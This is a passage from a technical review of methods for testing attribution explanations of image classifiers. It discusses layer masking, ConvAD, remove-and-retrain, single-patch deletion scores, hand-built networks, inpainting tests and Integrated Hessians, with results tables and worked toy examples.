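The mask covers three pixels at the start, one position after the first layer, and none after a second layer of the same size. In a plain stack of convolutions, the mask therefore disappears after a few layers, and values from the padding replace the missing content. Shortcuts slow this down because they copy a block's input along with its older, larger mask. Even so, in a standard ResNet-50, the mask for a single 16×16-pixel patch on the usual grid shrinks to one position after the first convolution and pooling layer, and is gone by the third of the network's four stages. The final average then includes the area under the patch, where the network has computed features from the patch's surroundings.

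### Three tests of layer masking

Balasubramanian and Feizi first masked increasingly large parts of ImageNet photographs and tracked ResNet-50's accuracy. They removed square patches in random order, most salient first, or least salient first, using an existing collection of saliency maps. The numbers below are areas under the accuracy curve, so a higher number means the model stayed more accurate as more of the image was masked.

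| Mask on 16×16 patches | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

When patches were replaced with black or grey squares, removing random patches hurt accuracy more than removing the most salient ones, so a random ranking would have scored better than the saliency map in a deletion test. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to the shape of the masked area. Salient patches tend to lie together and leave one large hole, while random patches leave holes scattered across the image. With layer masking, removing the salient patches did more damage. When they cut the images into irregular segments instead of squares, removing the salient segments did more damage even with black masks, which supports their explanation.

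Layer masking also spread the predictions more evenly over the classes, so the network no longer predicted the same few classes for most of the masked photographs. The average entropy was 2.57 with random black patches, equivalent to an even spread over about 13 classes, and 5.65 with layer masking, equivalent to about 285.

Most of the gain came from the padding. Averaged over all kinds of segment and all three orders, the area was 0.388 for black, 0.440 for grey and 0.560 for layer masking. When Balasubramanian and Feizi carried the mask through the layers but filled the masked cells with zeros instead of padding them, the area was 0.450, hardly better than for grey.

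Their second test checked whether a model can identify an object from the outline of its mask. A black hole in the shape of sunglasses may be enough for a model to predict "sunglasses". They masked the object exactly along its outline, then cut the mask into four quarters of 112×112 pixels and moved each to the opposite corner. The rearranged mask covers the same area but no longer has the object's shape. Layer masking had the lowest average accuracy with the object-shaped mask and the highest with the rearranged one, so they conclude that it relied least on the outline. The mask's colour also affected predictions, as black masks led to prairie grouse being classified as black grouse.

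The low accuracy with the object-shaped mask is better evidence than the accuracy with the rearranged mask. The rearranged mask usually uncovers part of the object, so a method that preserves visible content well will score higher on it whether or not it ignores outlines. Layer masking can't be fully independent of the outline, because the outline determines where the padding starts and which pixels it copies. It is fully independent only of the hidden pixels' values, which it sets to zero before the network uses them.

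For the third test, they computed LIME explanations of 512 photographs with each kind of mask. They then painted the 20 top-ranked segments grey and measured the remaining accuracy, where lower is better. On square patches, accuracy was 70 per cent for explanations computed with black, 61 per cent with grey and 33 per cent with layer masking. The result is more convincing because painting the segments grey should have favoured the explanations computed with grey. The explanations from layer masking also matched the object's outline better, with a cosine similarity of 0.250, against 0.078 for grey and 0.020 for black, though this is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness.

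Layer masking wasn't best on every network. MobileNet and EfficientNet were trained on images with grey patches, and when random square patches were masked, both kept more of their accuracy with grey masks than with layer masking (0.621 versus 0.605 for MobileNet, and 0.661 versus 0.561 for EfficientNet).

### Sparse convolution

The shrinking mask is also a problem when training networks to fill in missing parts of photographs, a common way to pre-train vision transformers before they learn to classify. *Designing BERT for Convolutional Networks* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) adapts this pre-training to convolutional networks with a method called SparK. It masks 60 per cent of each image in patches of 32×32 pixels and trains the network to reconstruct them.

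If the masked pixels are zeros, an ordinary convolution centred on a masked position still gives a non-zero result whenever its kernel reaches a visible pixel. Each 3×3 layer therefore shrinks the masked area by one position on every side. Tian and colleagues call this "mask pattern vanishing". A ResNet reduces the image to a quarter of its width early on, so a masked patch 32 pixels wide becomes eight positions wide. Four 3×3 convolutions then reduce its width to six, four, two and zero positions.

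SparK uses a sparse convolution, which computes a unit only if the centre of its kernel lies on a visible position. Engineers developed it for three-dimensional scans, where most of the space is empty and skipping it saves time. SparK uses it mainly to keep the masked area's shape the same through every layer at the same resolution. The trained network can later run with ordinary convolutions, because a full image has no masked positions to skip.

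Tian and colleagues compared the two kinds of masking by pre-training ConvNeXt-Small with each and then training it further on ImageNet. The model reached 84.1 per cent accuracy after pre-training with sparse convolution, 83.2 per cent after pre-training with zeros, and 83.1 per cent without pre-training. Using zeros removed nearly all of the benefit of pre-training, which is good evidence that they interfere with learning from masked images, but the experiment didn't test explanations.

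Keeping the mask's shape through the layers reduces the false edge but doesn't remove it. In the row with the bar masked, sparse convolution skips units 4, 5 and 6. Unit 7 has a visible centre, but its kernel still covers the zero at position 6, so it computes 5 − 0 = 5. The false response falls from 10 to 5. A network trained with such borders can learn to allow for them, but an off-the-shelf classifier hasn't been trained on them.

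### ConvAD

Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, also switch off units in a trained network, using a method called ConvAD. Alongside each convolution, ConvAD runs a second convolution on the mask, with equal weights that add up to 1, to get the fraction of visible cells under each kernel. ConvAD keeps the unit on if this fraction is above a threshold τ and otherwise sets it to zero before the next convolution.

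All the ConvAD experiments used τ = 0, so a unit stays on if any cell under its kernel is visible. This is the same rule as layer masking's max pooling, but ConvAD has no neighbour padding. A higher threshold would also switch off units near the border, but would lose some visible content. In the row, units 4 and 6 have a visible fraction of 1/3, and units 3 and 7 have 2/3, so with τ = 0.5 ConvAD would keep the same units as sparse convolution.

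Partial convolution, a 2018 technique for filling holes in images, also keeps the border units but scales them up to make up for the missing cells. A unit with one visible cell out of three is multiplied by three. This amplifies the false edge. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's test with random patches, partial convolution scored 0.192, barely above the score for black masking.

| Method | Masked cells under the kernel | Units it computes | Output with the bar masked | Removal effect of the bar |
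|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary zeros | 0 | all | 10 | −2 |
| Partial convolution | 0, rest scaled up | any visible cell | 22.5 | −14.5 |
| ConvAD, τ = 0 | 0 | any visible cell | 10 | −2 |
| Sparse convolution | 0 | visible centre | 5 | 3 |
| Layer masking | copied from neighbours | any visible cell | 0 | 8 |

In a single layer without constants, ConvAD thus gives the same result as ordinary zeros. In a deeper network the results differ, because ConvAD stops wholly masked positions from passing on constants. The row for ConvAD also holds only if the masked pixels start at zero. The algorithm as printed applies the mask only after the first convolution, so the border units there would still use the hidden pixels. In the row, all the units that respond to the bar are border units, so the output would stay at 8, as if nothing were masked. Chanchal and colleagues discuss such leakage and propose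 the threshold τ to reduce it.

### The robustness test and layer masking's poor score

Chanchal and colleagues judged a masking method by the explanations it led to. They used ReX, a program that searches for small sufficient sets of pixels, and pasted each set onto 100 backgrounds. They defined an explanation's robustness as the fraction of these backgrounds on which the network still gave the original class. The tests covered ResNet-50, RegNetY and EfficientNet-V2, with 150 images from each dataset.

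On plain backgrounds, explanations found with ConvAD were more robust than those found with any of the fixed fills. Chanchal and colleagues report an advantage of 30 to 40 per cent over the best fill. They point out that plain backgrounds are an easy test, because the network doesn't strongly favour any class for a blank picture, so a small piece of an object can decide the class. On a photograph, the piece has to outweigh what the background already shows. ConvAD's explanations were still more robust overall, though less uniformly.

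The sets of pixels found with ConvAD may be more robust partly because they are larger. To keep 90 per cent of ResNet-50's confidence on ImageNet photographs, ReX needed 24 per cent of the image with ConvAD, 11 per cent with a fill of zero and 13 per cent with the average. A larger piece of a dog should be easier to recognise on a new background. But the lightest and darkest fills gave sets nearly as large as ConvAD's, at 22 and 20 per cent, and these were still less robust.

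In a revised version of the paper, Chanchal and colleagues added layer masking to the comparison, and layer masking's explanations scored poorly for robustness. On ResNet-50 these explanations covered only 8 per cent of the image, a third of the area that ConvAD needed for the same confidence, so their small size may again explain the low score. Size can't explain the result on RegNetY, where the two methods' explanations covered 15 and 16 per cent of the image and Chanchal and colleagues still report a large gap in robustness.

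They also counted how often ReX found an explanation within a given band of confidence, such as 30 to 50 per cent of the original. On ResNet-50, it succeeded about twice as often with ConvAD as with layer masking. ConvAD's advantage was 15 per cent on EfficientNet-V2, while layer masking was 3 per cent ahead on RegNetY. The ResNet-50 result may reflect sudden jumps in confidence with layer masking. Between the lowest and highest confidence levels, the average set of pixels grew only from 5 to 8 per cent of the image with layer masking, but from 7 to 24 per cent with ConvAD. If a few more pixels raise the confidence from low to nearly full, ReX will find few explanations in the bands between.

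### Why the two papers can disagree

Balasubramanian and Feizi count it as a success if the network keeps its answer when much of the image is missing, while Chanchal and colleagues require that the pixels that sufficed under the mask still suffice on another background with no mask. The same property of a method can make it do well on the first criterion and badly on the second.

Suppose the last feature map, which the network averages globally, has 49 positions, and each of the four visible ones contributes 12 to the "dog" logit. Layer masking averages over only the visible positions, so the logit is 12 and four positions look sufficient. When the same pixels are pasted onto a plain background, the network averages over all 49 positions. If the background contributes nothing, the logit falls to 48/49, or about 1. ConvAD's published algorithm doesn't rescale the average to the visible positions,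 so the search has to collect more of the dog before the network is confident. The larger set is then more likely to be classified as a dog after pasting. RegNetY is again the exception, because the sets were equally large there. On that network, layer masking's sets may fail after pasting because the smooth edges created by its padding are replaced with hard ones.

Neither criterion measures whether an explanation matches what the network computed on the original photograph. A network that ignored masks would meet the first one perfectly. The second penalises an explanation for interactions with the original surroundings. If a network recognises a snowplough partly from the snow, the blade and the snow share a dividend that disappears when someone pastes the blade onto a beach. The blade would then score low on robustness because of how the network works, not because the mask is faulty.

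The evidence for using layer masking in a deletion test is still stronger, because experiments on it tested for the artefact directly. Layer masking restored the expected order of random and salient patches, and ConvAD has no comparable result. The variant closest to ConvAD in Balasubramanian and Feizi's experiments, which carried the mask but filled with zeros, gave only a small gain over grey. ConvAD's robustness results matter more to someone who wants a small set of pixels that identifies the object elsewhere.

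### Interactions across the border

Layer masking keeps black squares and their edges out of the computation. It can't restore what a unit at the mask's border would have computed from the missing pixels, so it doesn't separate a region's own contribution from its interactions with other regions.

In the row with the bar, the output is 0 when the bar is masked. When only the bar is visible, the padding extends its 9s over the rest of the row, leaving no edge, so the output is again 0. It is also 0 when everything is masked. With both the bar and its surroundings visible, the output is 8, so the second difference is 8 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 8. The whole output is an interaction between the two, because a rise in brightness needs a dark side and a bright side. Removing either one lowers the output by 8, so their removal effects add up to 16 for an output of 8. Layer masking corrects the misleading −2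 that zeros gave, but the bar's removal effect of 8 is not the contribution of the bar alone.

Neighbour padding also fills in missing content. Balasubramanian and Feizi object to generative inpainting because it may redraw a dog's snout that has been masked. Padding does the same, crudely, wherever a region looks like its surroundings. In the five-pixel network with the ReLU, all pixels equal 1, so the padding replaces any masked pixel with another 1. Every removal effect is therefore 0, whereas black masks gave 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. A unit now turns off only when all three of its pixels are masked. Each unit was an AND of its pixels with black masks, but with layer masking it is an OR, which has positive dividends for single pixels and negative ones for pairs.

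A more basic objection is that a faithfulness test is supposed to examine a given network, but layer masking runs a modified one, with extra padding, extra masks and a different average. An explanation could therefore be faithful to the modified network and wrong about the original.

The usual reply is that carrying a mask through the layers doesn't change the network's output when the whole image is visible. In that case, layer masking's formulas reduce to those of the original network, and Chanchal and colleagues prove the equivalent for ConvAD. The weights also stay the same, whereas retraining on masked images replaces the network with what Balasubramanian and Feizi call a surrogate. The original network has no built-in way to process a photograph with an ear's pixels missing, so painting the ear grey is also a choice about what "missing" means.

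The reply is right that no method of masking is neutral, but methods that agree on intact images can still disagree on masked ones. Zeros and layer masking give the same output for the intact five-pixel image, yet the effect of removing pixel 3 is 3 with zeros and 0 with layer masking. A deletion test depends almost entirely on masked images, where the proof of equivalence doesn't apply. Its result therefore depends on both the network and the masking method, so a tester who uses layer masking should report it, just as one who covers pixels with a grey square would report the square's colour.

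## Training on masked images and removing one patch at a time

Layer masking keeps a network's weights and changes how the network processes a masked image. A tester can instead keep the ordinary convolutions and train the network on masked images until masks no longer disturb it. Masked images are then no longer out of distribution, but training changes the weights, so the tested network may no longer be the one the attribution was meant to explain.

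### Retraining after every removal

The best-known version is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They replace the most highly attributed pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better attribution. The test requires a lot of computation because they train five networks for each attribution method and each fraction of pixels removed.

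Many popular methods did no better in ROAR than a random ranking of the pixels. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did better, and both measure the network's sensitivity to each pixel on many noisy copies of the image.

A correct attribution can get a poor result in ROAR. Suppose the original network recognises dogs only by the head, and the attribution marks the head. ROAR masks the head in every image, the new network learns to recognise dogs by their legs, and accuracy doesn't fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate isn't the one that produced the attributions, although it has the same architecture. According to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), the accuracy that retraining can reach depends on how much information about the class remains in the altered images. That is a property of the data rather than of the original network. For this reason,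 Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison of tests in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022).

This makes an experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) hard to interpret. When pixels were removed from the small photographs of CIFAR-10 in the order given by Integrated Gradients or either of two other methods, retrained networks kept the original accuracy until 70 per cent of the pixels were gone. The methods may have ranked unimportant pixels first, or the original network may have relied on those pixels and the retrained one found a substitute among the rest.

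*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If an attribution marks the ears of every dog, masking them leaves two grey triangles near the top of the picture, which the network can learn to associate with dogs.

### Training once with random masks

Randomly placed masks carry no information about the class, and a single network trained on them can be used to test every attribution. Brocki and Chung (2023) trained networks this way in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes an earlier method, Eval-X, from 2021, which trains one network with each pixel masked half the time.

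Brocki and Chung mask images in half of the training batches. In each of these batches, they set scattered pixels to zero, with a new randomly drawn probability for each batch, and add square holes of random size. On ImageNet, the scattered pixels make up at most 30 per cent of the image and the squares are up to 10 pixels wide. Training this way lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2 to 74.7 per cent on ImageNet, and from 83.5 to 81.5 per cent on Food101, a collection of photographs of dishes.

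They then ran two deletion tests on each attribution, one from the highest score down and one from the lowest score up, and measured the area between the two curves. A random ranking scores 0. On Food101, Integrated Gradients scored 11.6 with ordinary training and 67.7 with masked training. SmoothGrad-Squared hardly changed, going from 31.2 to 31.3.

Integrated Gradients gives negative scores to pixels that count against the class, while SmoothGrad-Squared gives only positive scores. Removing evidence against a class should raise its logit. When the lowest-scored pixels were removed, the logit rose at first in the network trained on masked images but fell immediately in the ordinary network. The masking artefact probably lowered the logit by more than removing the counter-evidence raised it, which made a correct negative score look wrong.

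Training on masked images doesn't prepare a network for every mask. Brocki and Chung warn that training with random masks protects only against random damage, and that an attribution may select pixels whose removal acts as an adversarial example. Their curves also include almost empty images, which rarely occur in training. The curves still depend on the order of removal because pixels are removed cumulatively.

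### Removing one patch from an intact image

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid the last two problems by never masking more than one patch. They call their test the in-domain single-deletion score, or IDSDS. It has four steps:

1. Take a trained network and train it for 30 more epochs on ImageNet. In half of the training images, mask one of 16 equal patches, chosen at random. The baseline is zero after the usual normalisation of the pixels, which amounts to the average colour.
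2. For each test image, mask each of the 16 patches in turn, and record the drop in the logit of the correct class.
3. Add up the attribution within each patch.
4. Rank the 16 drops and the 16 sums, and correlate the two rankings.

For one image with patches 1 to 16, the score is

r(A₁ … A₁₆, D₁ … D₁₆), where Dₘ = f(x) − f(x with patch m masked),

and Aₘ is the sum of the attribution in patch m. Here r is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders agree, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The IDSDS is the average over all test images.

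Training and testing use intact and masked images in exactly the same proportions. The 16 comparisons for a test image use the intact image 16 times and each masked version once. The masks can't reveal the class, because their position is random. Every drop is measured from the intact image, so the order of removal can't affect the result. The score uses only ranks, so larger logits can't raise a network's score, and networks can be compared with one another.

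### Which attributions and networks score well

Hesse and colleagues tested 23 attribution methods, most of them on ResNet-50. They also ran the same single-patch test without the extra training, and a deletion test in 32 steps. Higher scores are better in every column of the table, but the deletion scores are on a different scale from the other two.

| Attribution on ResNet-50 | IDSDS | Same test, no extra training | Deletion test |
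|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, uniform baseline | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.198 |
| The same, signs dropped | 0.125 | 0.209 | 0.273 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 | 0.537 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.208 | 0.162 |
| The same, with SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.075 | 0.168 | 0.395 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 | 0.480 |

The extra training lowered Grad-CAM's score by almost a third and hardly affected Integrated Gradients, so a different method ranked first. The ranking otherwise stayed mostly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two single-patch tests. Missingness bias therefore matters less when only one patch is removed than the experiments with half-masked photographs might suggest.

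The deletion test ranks attribution methods quite differently from the IDSDS. RISE scores a pixel by averaging the model's output over many random masks that leave the pixel visible. That average reflects the output on heavily masked images, which also make up most of a deletion test, whereas the IDSDS compares only nearly intact ones. Dropping the signs of the attributions likewise raised scores in the deletion test and lowered them in the IDSDS. To check whether distance from the original image was the cause, Hesse and colleagues recomputed the attribution after every removal. The signed versions then scored higher in the deletion test as well. An attribution computed on the intact image may not apply to an image with half its patches missing.

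Two networks designed to be explainable did better than any method on ResNet-50. A B-cos network, whose layers are built to yield its own attributions, scored 0.314, and BagNet-33 scored 0.797. Among ordinary networks, most attribution methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and lower on a vision transformer. Scores also fell as ResNets became deeper or wider. Removing batch normalisation raised the score of every method tested, and removing the remaining biases raised almost all of them further. Across networks, the best score tended to fall as accuracy rose.

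Hesse and colleagues interpret these differences as differences in how correct the attributions are, but interactions between patches could also explain at least some of them. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each of the 16 patches measures 56×56 pixels, and a BagNet with 33-pixel receptive fields can't combine two patches that don't touch. As a result, 78 of the 120 pairs of patches can't interact in the logit. VGG-16 also showed fewer distant interactions than the deeper networks in Brendel and Bethge's experiment. In the five-pixel network, the constant −2 created all the interactions, and without it the network was additive. Removing the biases from a trained network doesn't make it additive, because it also has negative weights, but it leaves fewer thresholds that a mask can push a unit across.

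### What each drop still contains

The drop from masking a patch is a removal effect, the sum of the dividends of all sets that include the patch. With 16 patches, each patch belongs to 32,768 sets. Training on masked images changes the sizes of these dividends and may remove those that came only from the grey square, but the drop is still the sum of all that remain.

The IDSDS therefore favours attributions that credit each member of a set with the set's whole dividend. The clearest case is occlusion, which Hesse and colleagues didn't include. Occlusion attributes to each patch the drop in output from masking it, so with the same patches and baseline as the IDSDS, it would score exactly 1 on any network.

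Shapley values instead divide each dividend among its patches, which lowers the score if it changes the order of the patches. The order stays the same in the five-pixel network, so the Shapley values score 1. In the earlier example with the four pixels a, b, c and d, pixel a ranks last by the drops and first by the Shapley values, with the other three tied. The Shapley values therefore score −1, the worst possible, although their order did best in the deletion test on the same network.

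Redundant parts, such as the dog's head and legs in the earlier example, are also still a problem. The ranking of their drops depends on whatever small differences remain, so an attribution that correctly marks both parts gets no credit for doing so.

Hesse and colleagues concede in an appendix that tests of this kind assume the network processes each feature independently, which isn't necessarily true. They reply that the exact explanation is the network itself, so any useful explanation must simplify, and there is no rule for how much. This is a good defence of the test for attributions meant to predict the effect of removing a single patch, but it doesn't justify calling another attribution incorrect because it divides interactions differently.

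The test also ranked attribution methods almost the same way with other baselines. The rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.99 for random values and 0.96 for blur. But this is little evidence about interactions, because in the five-pixel network, changing the baseline from black to mid-grey changed every dividend without changing the order of the removal effects. The number of patches mattered more than the baseline. With 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to tell apart with confidence, although their ranking still had a correlation of 0.90 with the 16-patch ranking.

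The extra training might also change how the network works. On intact photographs, ResNet-50 behaved similarly before and after it. Accuracy went from 76.1 to 76.9 per cent, and the Grad-CAM maps were similar. The probabilities that the old and new versions gave to the correct class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. On masked images the two versions differ considerably. With the most damaging patch masked, accuracy was 41.9 per cent before the training and 54.0 per cent after it. Hesse and colleagues take the gain as a sign that the mask has become familiar. But a network that is often trained on dogs without heads may also learn to rely more on the legs, which would turn an AND between head and legs into an OR. The training could then change the interactions that contribute to the drops, and a comparison on intact images wouldn't reveal it.

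### A network with a known attribution

All these tests judge an attribution by measuring the network, because nobody knows the true attribution. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by setting a network's weights by hand. Designing only the images would not have ensured that the network used the intended features. They trained a network on pictures that each had one object in the centre and one at the edge, intending both to matter. The network classified every picture correctly, but it did no better than chance when only the central object was visible.

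Their main network counts coloured pixels. Each image has a dark grey background, with red, green and blue values of 20, and four shapes speckled with one colour each. The class is the colour with the most pixels. The first layers detect a colour value, such as 127, by subtracting two step functions:

step above i: S(x, i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)),

exactly n: E(x, n) = ReLU(S(x, n − 1) − S(x, n)).

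For whole numbers, S is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise, so E is 1 only if x equals n. Another unit combines the three colour channels of a single pixel as ReLU(E_red + E_green + E_blue − 2), the same AND of three inputs as in the five-pixel network. Convolutions then add up the detections, so each pixel of a colour adds exactly 1 to that colour's logit. In the true attribution, pixels of the winning colour get 1, background pixels get 0, and pixels of the other three colours get −1 because they lower the winning colour's probability.

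To imitate how a trained network responds to unfamiliar input, Zhang and colleagues add channels that activate at any pixel whose colour is neither one of the four nor the background. These channels feed into the counting through random connections. Masking a pixel with the background colour lowers the count by exactly 1. Masking it with black, which looks almost the same to a person, also activates the extra channels. If these add 3 to the logit, blacking out a pixel that supports the class raises the logit by 2.

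Integrated Gradients with a black baseline scored below the 0.5 that Zhang and colleagues required for agreement with the truth, but it passed when the baseline was the background colour. Occlusion also became much more precise with the background colour.

To evaluate the tests themselves, they then ranked eight attribution methods by agreement with the truth and compared this ranking with those from the insertion test, the deletion test and Sensitivity-N. Sensitivity-N masks random sets of N pixels and correlates the change in output with the sum of those pixels' attributions. The table also gives Spearman correlations calculated with the standard formula from the rankings in the paper's appendix.

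| Test | Published, with the response to unseen input | Published, without it | From the printed ranks, with it | From the printed ranks, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 | −0.36 | 0.76 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 | −0.19 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

Either way, all three tests agree better with the true ranking when the artificial response is absent, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that such tests are unreliable. But the true ranking also changes between the two conditions, because it is based only on pixels that support the class when the response is present and on all relevant pixels when it is absent. The deletion test ranked the eight methods identically in both conditions, so its improvement comes entirely from the change in the true ranking. With the ranking based on all relevant pixels in both conditions, insertion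 improves from 0.50 to 0.76 and Sensitivity-N only from 0.40 to 0.43. None of the three tests improves when both conditions use the ranking based on supporting pixels.

Most of the change in the insertion test comes from one method, DeepSHAP, which moved from last place to first. According to the appendix, the network in the second condition also still had the extra channels. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence of how much artefacts distort a ranking of methods. The failure of the black baseline is better evidence that an almost invisible difference in the mask can spoil a measurement, though the network was built to react to such differences.

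AttributionLab provides even less evidence about interactions. With the right baseline, each pixel adds its 1 to the logit regardless of the other pixels, so the only interactions come from the softmax. A second network does have strong interactions. It outputs the remainder when the number of white pixels is divided by 30. With 100 white pixels, the output is 10. It falls to 0 after 10 are removed, jumps to 29 when one more is removed, and returns to 10 after 30 removals.

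The ordinary deletion test fails on this network, so Zhang and colleagues changed the test. They masked one pixel at a time and recorded only whether the output differed from the previous step. With this rule, the three tests correlated with the truth at 0.94 to 1.00. The rule works because it ignores the size and direction of each change, and therefore all information about how the pixels combine. The true attribution also lacks this information, since it gives every white pixel a value of 1.

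### Painting something else into the gap

If masks cause trouble because they look unnatural, one could fill the gap with something natural. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) does this with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. But the model may restore what the tester removed, a danger Balasubramanian and Feizi also raised.

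Cohen and colleagues don't discuss this danger directly, but their procedure reduces it. They take the class that the network considered second most likely, say "cat", and prompt the generator with it to fill the highest-ranked patches. The test succeeds only if the network's answer changes to "cat". It fails if the answer changes to "jigsaw puzzle" or if the generator restores the dog. They repeat this with 10 to 50 per cent of the image filled and avoid larger areas, where the generator often adds another object.

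They also weight each success. After the painting, they compute the attribution for "cat" and measure the share of its top pixels that lies either in the painted area or where the attribution for "cat" was already high. This is supposed to confirm that the painted pixels caused the change.

The procedure replaces one problem with another, because the test now adds evidence for the cat as well as removing evidence for the dog. Suppose the logits are 5 for "dog" and 3 for "cat", and a poor attribution marks part of a bare wall. If the generator paints a cat there and adds 4 to the "cat" logit, the answer changes, although the dog is untouched and the wall had contributed nothing. The weight doesn't correct for this error, because the new evidence is in the painted area. Random patches scored lower than most attributions, so painting a cat doesn't work equally well everywhere. But the score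 depends partly on how easily a cat can be painted in the marked area.

On three convolutional networks, SmoothGrad ranked first under masking by deletion, blur or average colour, while Grad-CAM or FullGrad ranked first under inpainting. FullGrad combines the network's sensitivities from several layers. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad benefited from its scattered maps, because scattered holes disturb a convolutional network most. This agrees with the damage random patches did in the layer-masking experiments. But inpainting may itself favour compact maps, because the generator handles scattered single pixels badly and needs connected patches to paint anything recognisable.

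To compare the tests, Cohen and colleagues rescaled each test's scores and measured the distance between the average attribution method and random patches. On ResNet-50, the distance was 0.49 with inpainting, 0.43 with blur, 0.26 with deletion and 0.22 with the average colour. On VGG, it was 0.55 with inpainting and 0.42 with blur, the next highest. On a vision transformer, it was 0.57 with inpainting, about the same with blur and the average colour, and only 0.19 with deletion. They conclude that transformers tolerate unnatural images better. The result for deletion suggests that this tolerance has limits.

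In a user study, 22 people gave 656 answers about which of two attribution maps better fitted the picture and its predicted class. One map came from the method that the inpainting test ranked highest, and the other from the method that an older test ranked highest. The study included only images on which the two disagreed. Participants overwhelmingly chose the map from the inpainting test's top method. This result measures only plausibility, since the participants couldn't see what the network had used, though Cohen and colleagues read it as support for faithfulness as well.

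The generator also limits which images a tester can use. The experiments included only classes that the classifier recognised in at least half of 20 generated images, which left 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for ResNet-50 and VGG.

Replacing a region with natural content doesn't separate the region's own contribution from its interactions with other regions. If a generator turns a dog's ear into a cat's ear, the change in output includes the effect of losing the combination of dog's ear and dog's cheek, plus any effect of the new combination of cat's ear and dog's cheek. A grey square rarely forms a meaningful pattern with its surroundings, but a generator is designed to produce content that fits them.

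## Testing an explanation of a pair of regions

The drop in output after masking a dog's ear combines the ear's own contribution with its interactions with other regions. Some explanations separate the two by giving one score to the eye, one to the ear, and another to the pair. The pair score is harder to test because a mask can remove the eye or the ear, but it can't remove their combination while leaving both in place.

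Pair scores can show information that single scores do not. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) compared two language models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". A transformer rated it positive, and its pair score for "not" and "bad" was positive even though "bad" is a negative word. A small convolutional network rated it negative, and most of its pair scores were negative.

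### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues compute pair scores by applying Integrated Gradients to itself. For a feature i with value xᵢ and baseline xᵢ′, Integrated Gradients gives

φᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ on the straight path from the baseline to the input.

This attribution is itself a function of the input, so one can ask how much feature j contributed to it. The answer is the Integrated Hessian of the two features, Γᵢⱼ = φⱼ(φᵢ). For two different features it works out as

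Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) × the average of αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ,

where α and β each run from 0 to 1 and the derivative is taken at the point a fraction αβ of the way from the baseline to the input. Γᵢⱼ equals Γⱼᵢ. All the scores, including each feature's score with itself, add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Janizek and colleagues interpret Γᵢᵢ as the feature's main effect, which is what remains of its attribution after its interactions are subtracted.

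For f = x₁x₂, with both features at 1 and a baseline of 0, the mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere and the average of αβ is 1/4, so Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ are each 1/4. Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2, which leaves 1/4 for Γ₁₁ and 1/4 for Γ₂₂. Half of the product therefore counts as main effects, although neither feature contributes anything without the other. Dividends assign the whole 1 to the pair. Both methods are valid, so a tester has to choose one before calling a pair score wrong.

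Integrated Hessians needs an adjustment for ReLU networks, whose second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth curve close to it, when they compute the explanation, without retraining the network. With a very sharp SoftPlus, the method assigns a unit from the five-pixel network, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), about 0.09 for each ordered pair of pixels and 0.15 for each pixel with itself. The unit's only dividend is 1, and it belongs to all three pixels together. Integrated Hessians has no score for triples, so it divides this dividend among the pairs and the single pixels, and the nine scores add up to 1.

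### Putting the noise in the label

Masking the highest-ranked pair and measuring the drop in output can favour an explanation that ranks the wrong pair first, because masking both members of a pair also removes what each contributes alone. Janizek and colleagues reject this test using the function x₁ + x₂ + 0.1·x₃x₄. With all four features at 1, the output is 2.1. Only x₃ and x₄ interact, but masking them lowers the output by 0.1, while masking x₁ and x₂ lowers it by 2.

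A second difference would get this example right, since it is 0 for x₁ and x₂ and 0.1 for x₃ and x₄. Janizek and colleagues chose another way, which doesn't mask the input at all:

1. Draw ten independent features from a normal distribution.
2. Choose 20 of the 45 possible pairs and apply the same function to each, such as the product or the maximum of its two features. The label is the sum of these 20 terms, with random weights that add up to 1.
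3. Train a network on these labels. It explained over 99 per cent of their variance.
4. Rank the pairs with the explanation method under test. Following the ranking, multiply one term after another by random noise in the label, and leave the features as they are.
5. Retrain after each step and measure the error. A faster rise indicates a better ranking, because the method found the large terms first.

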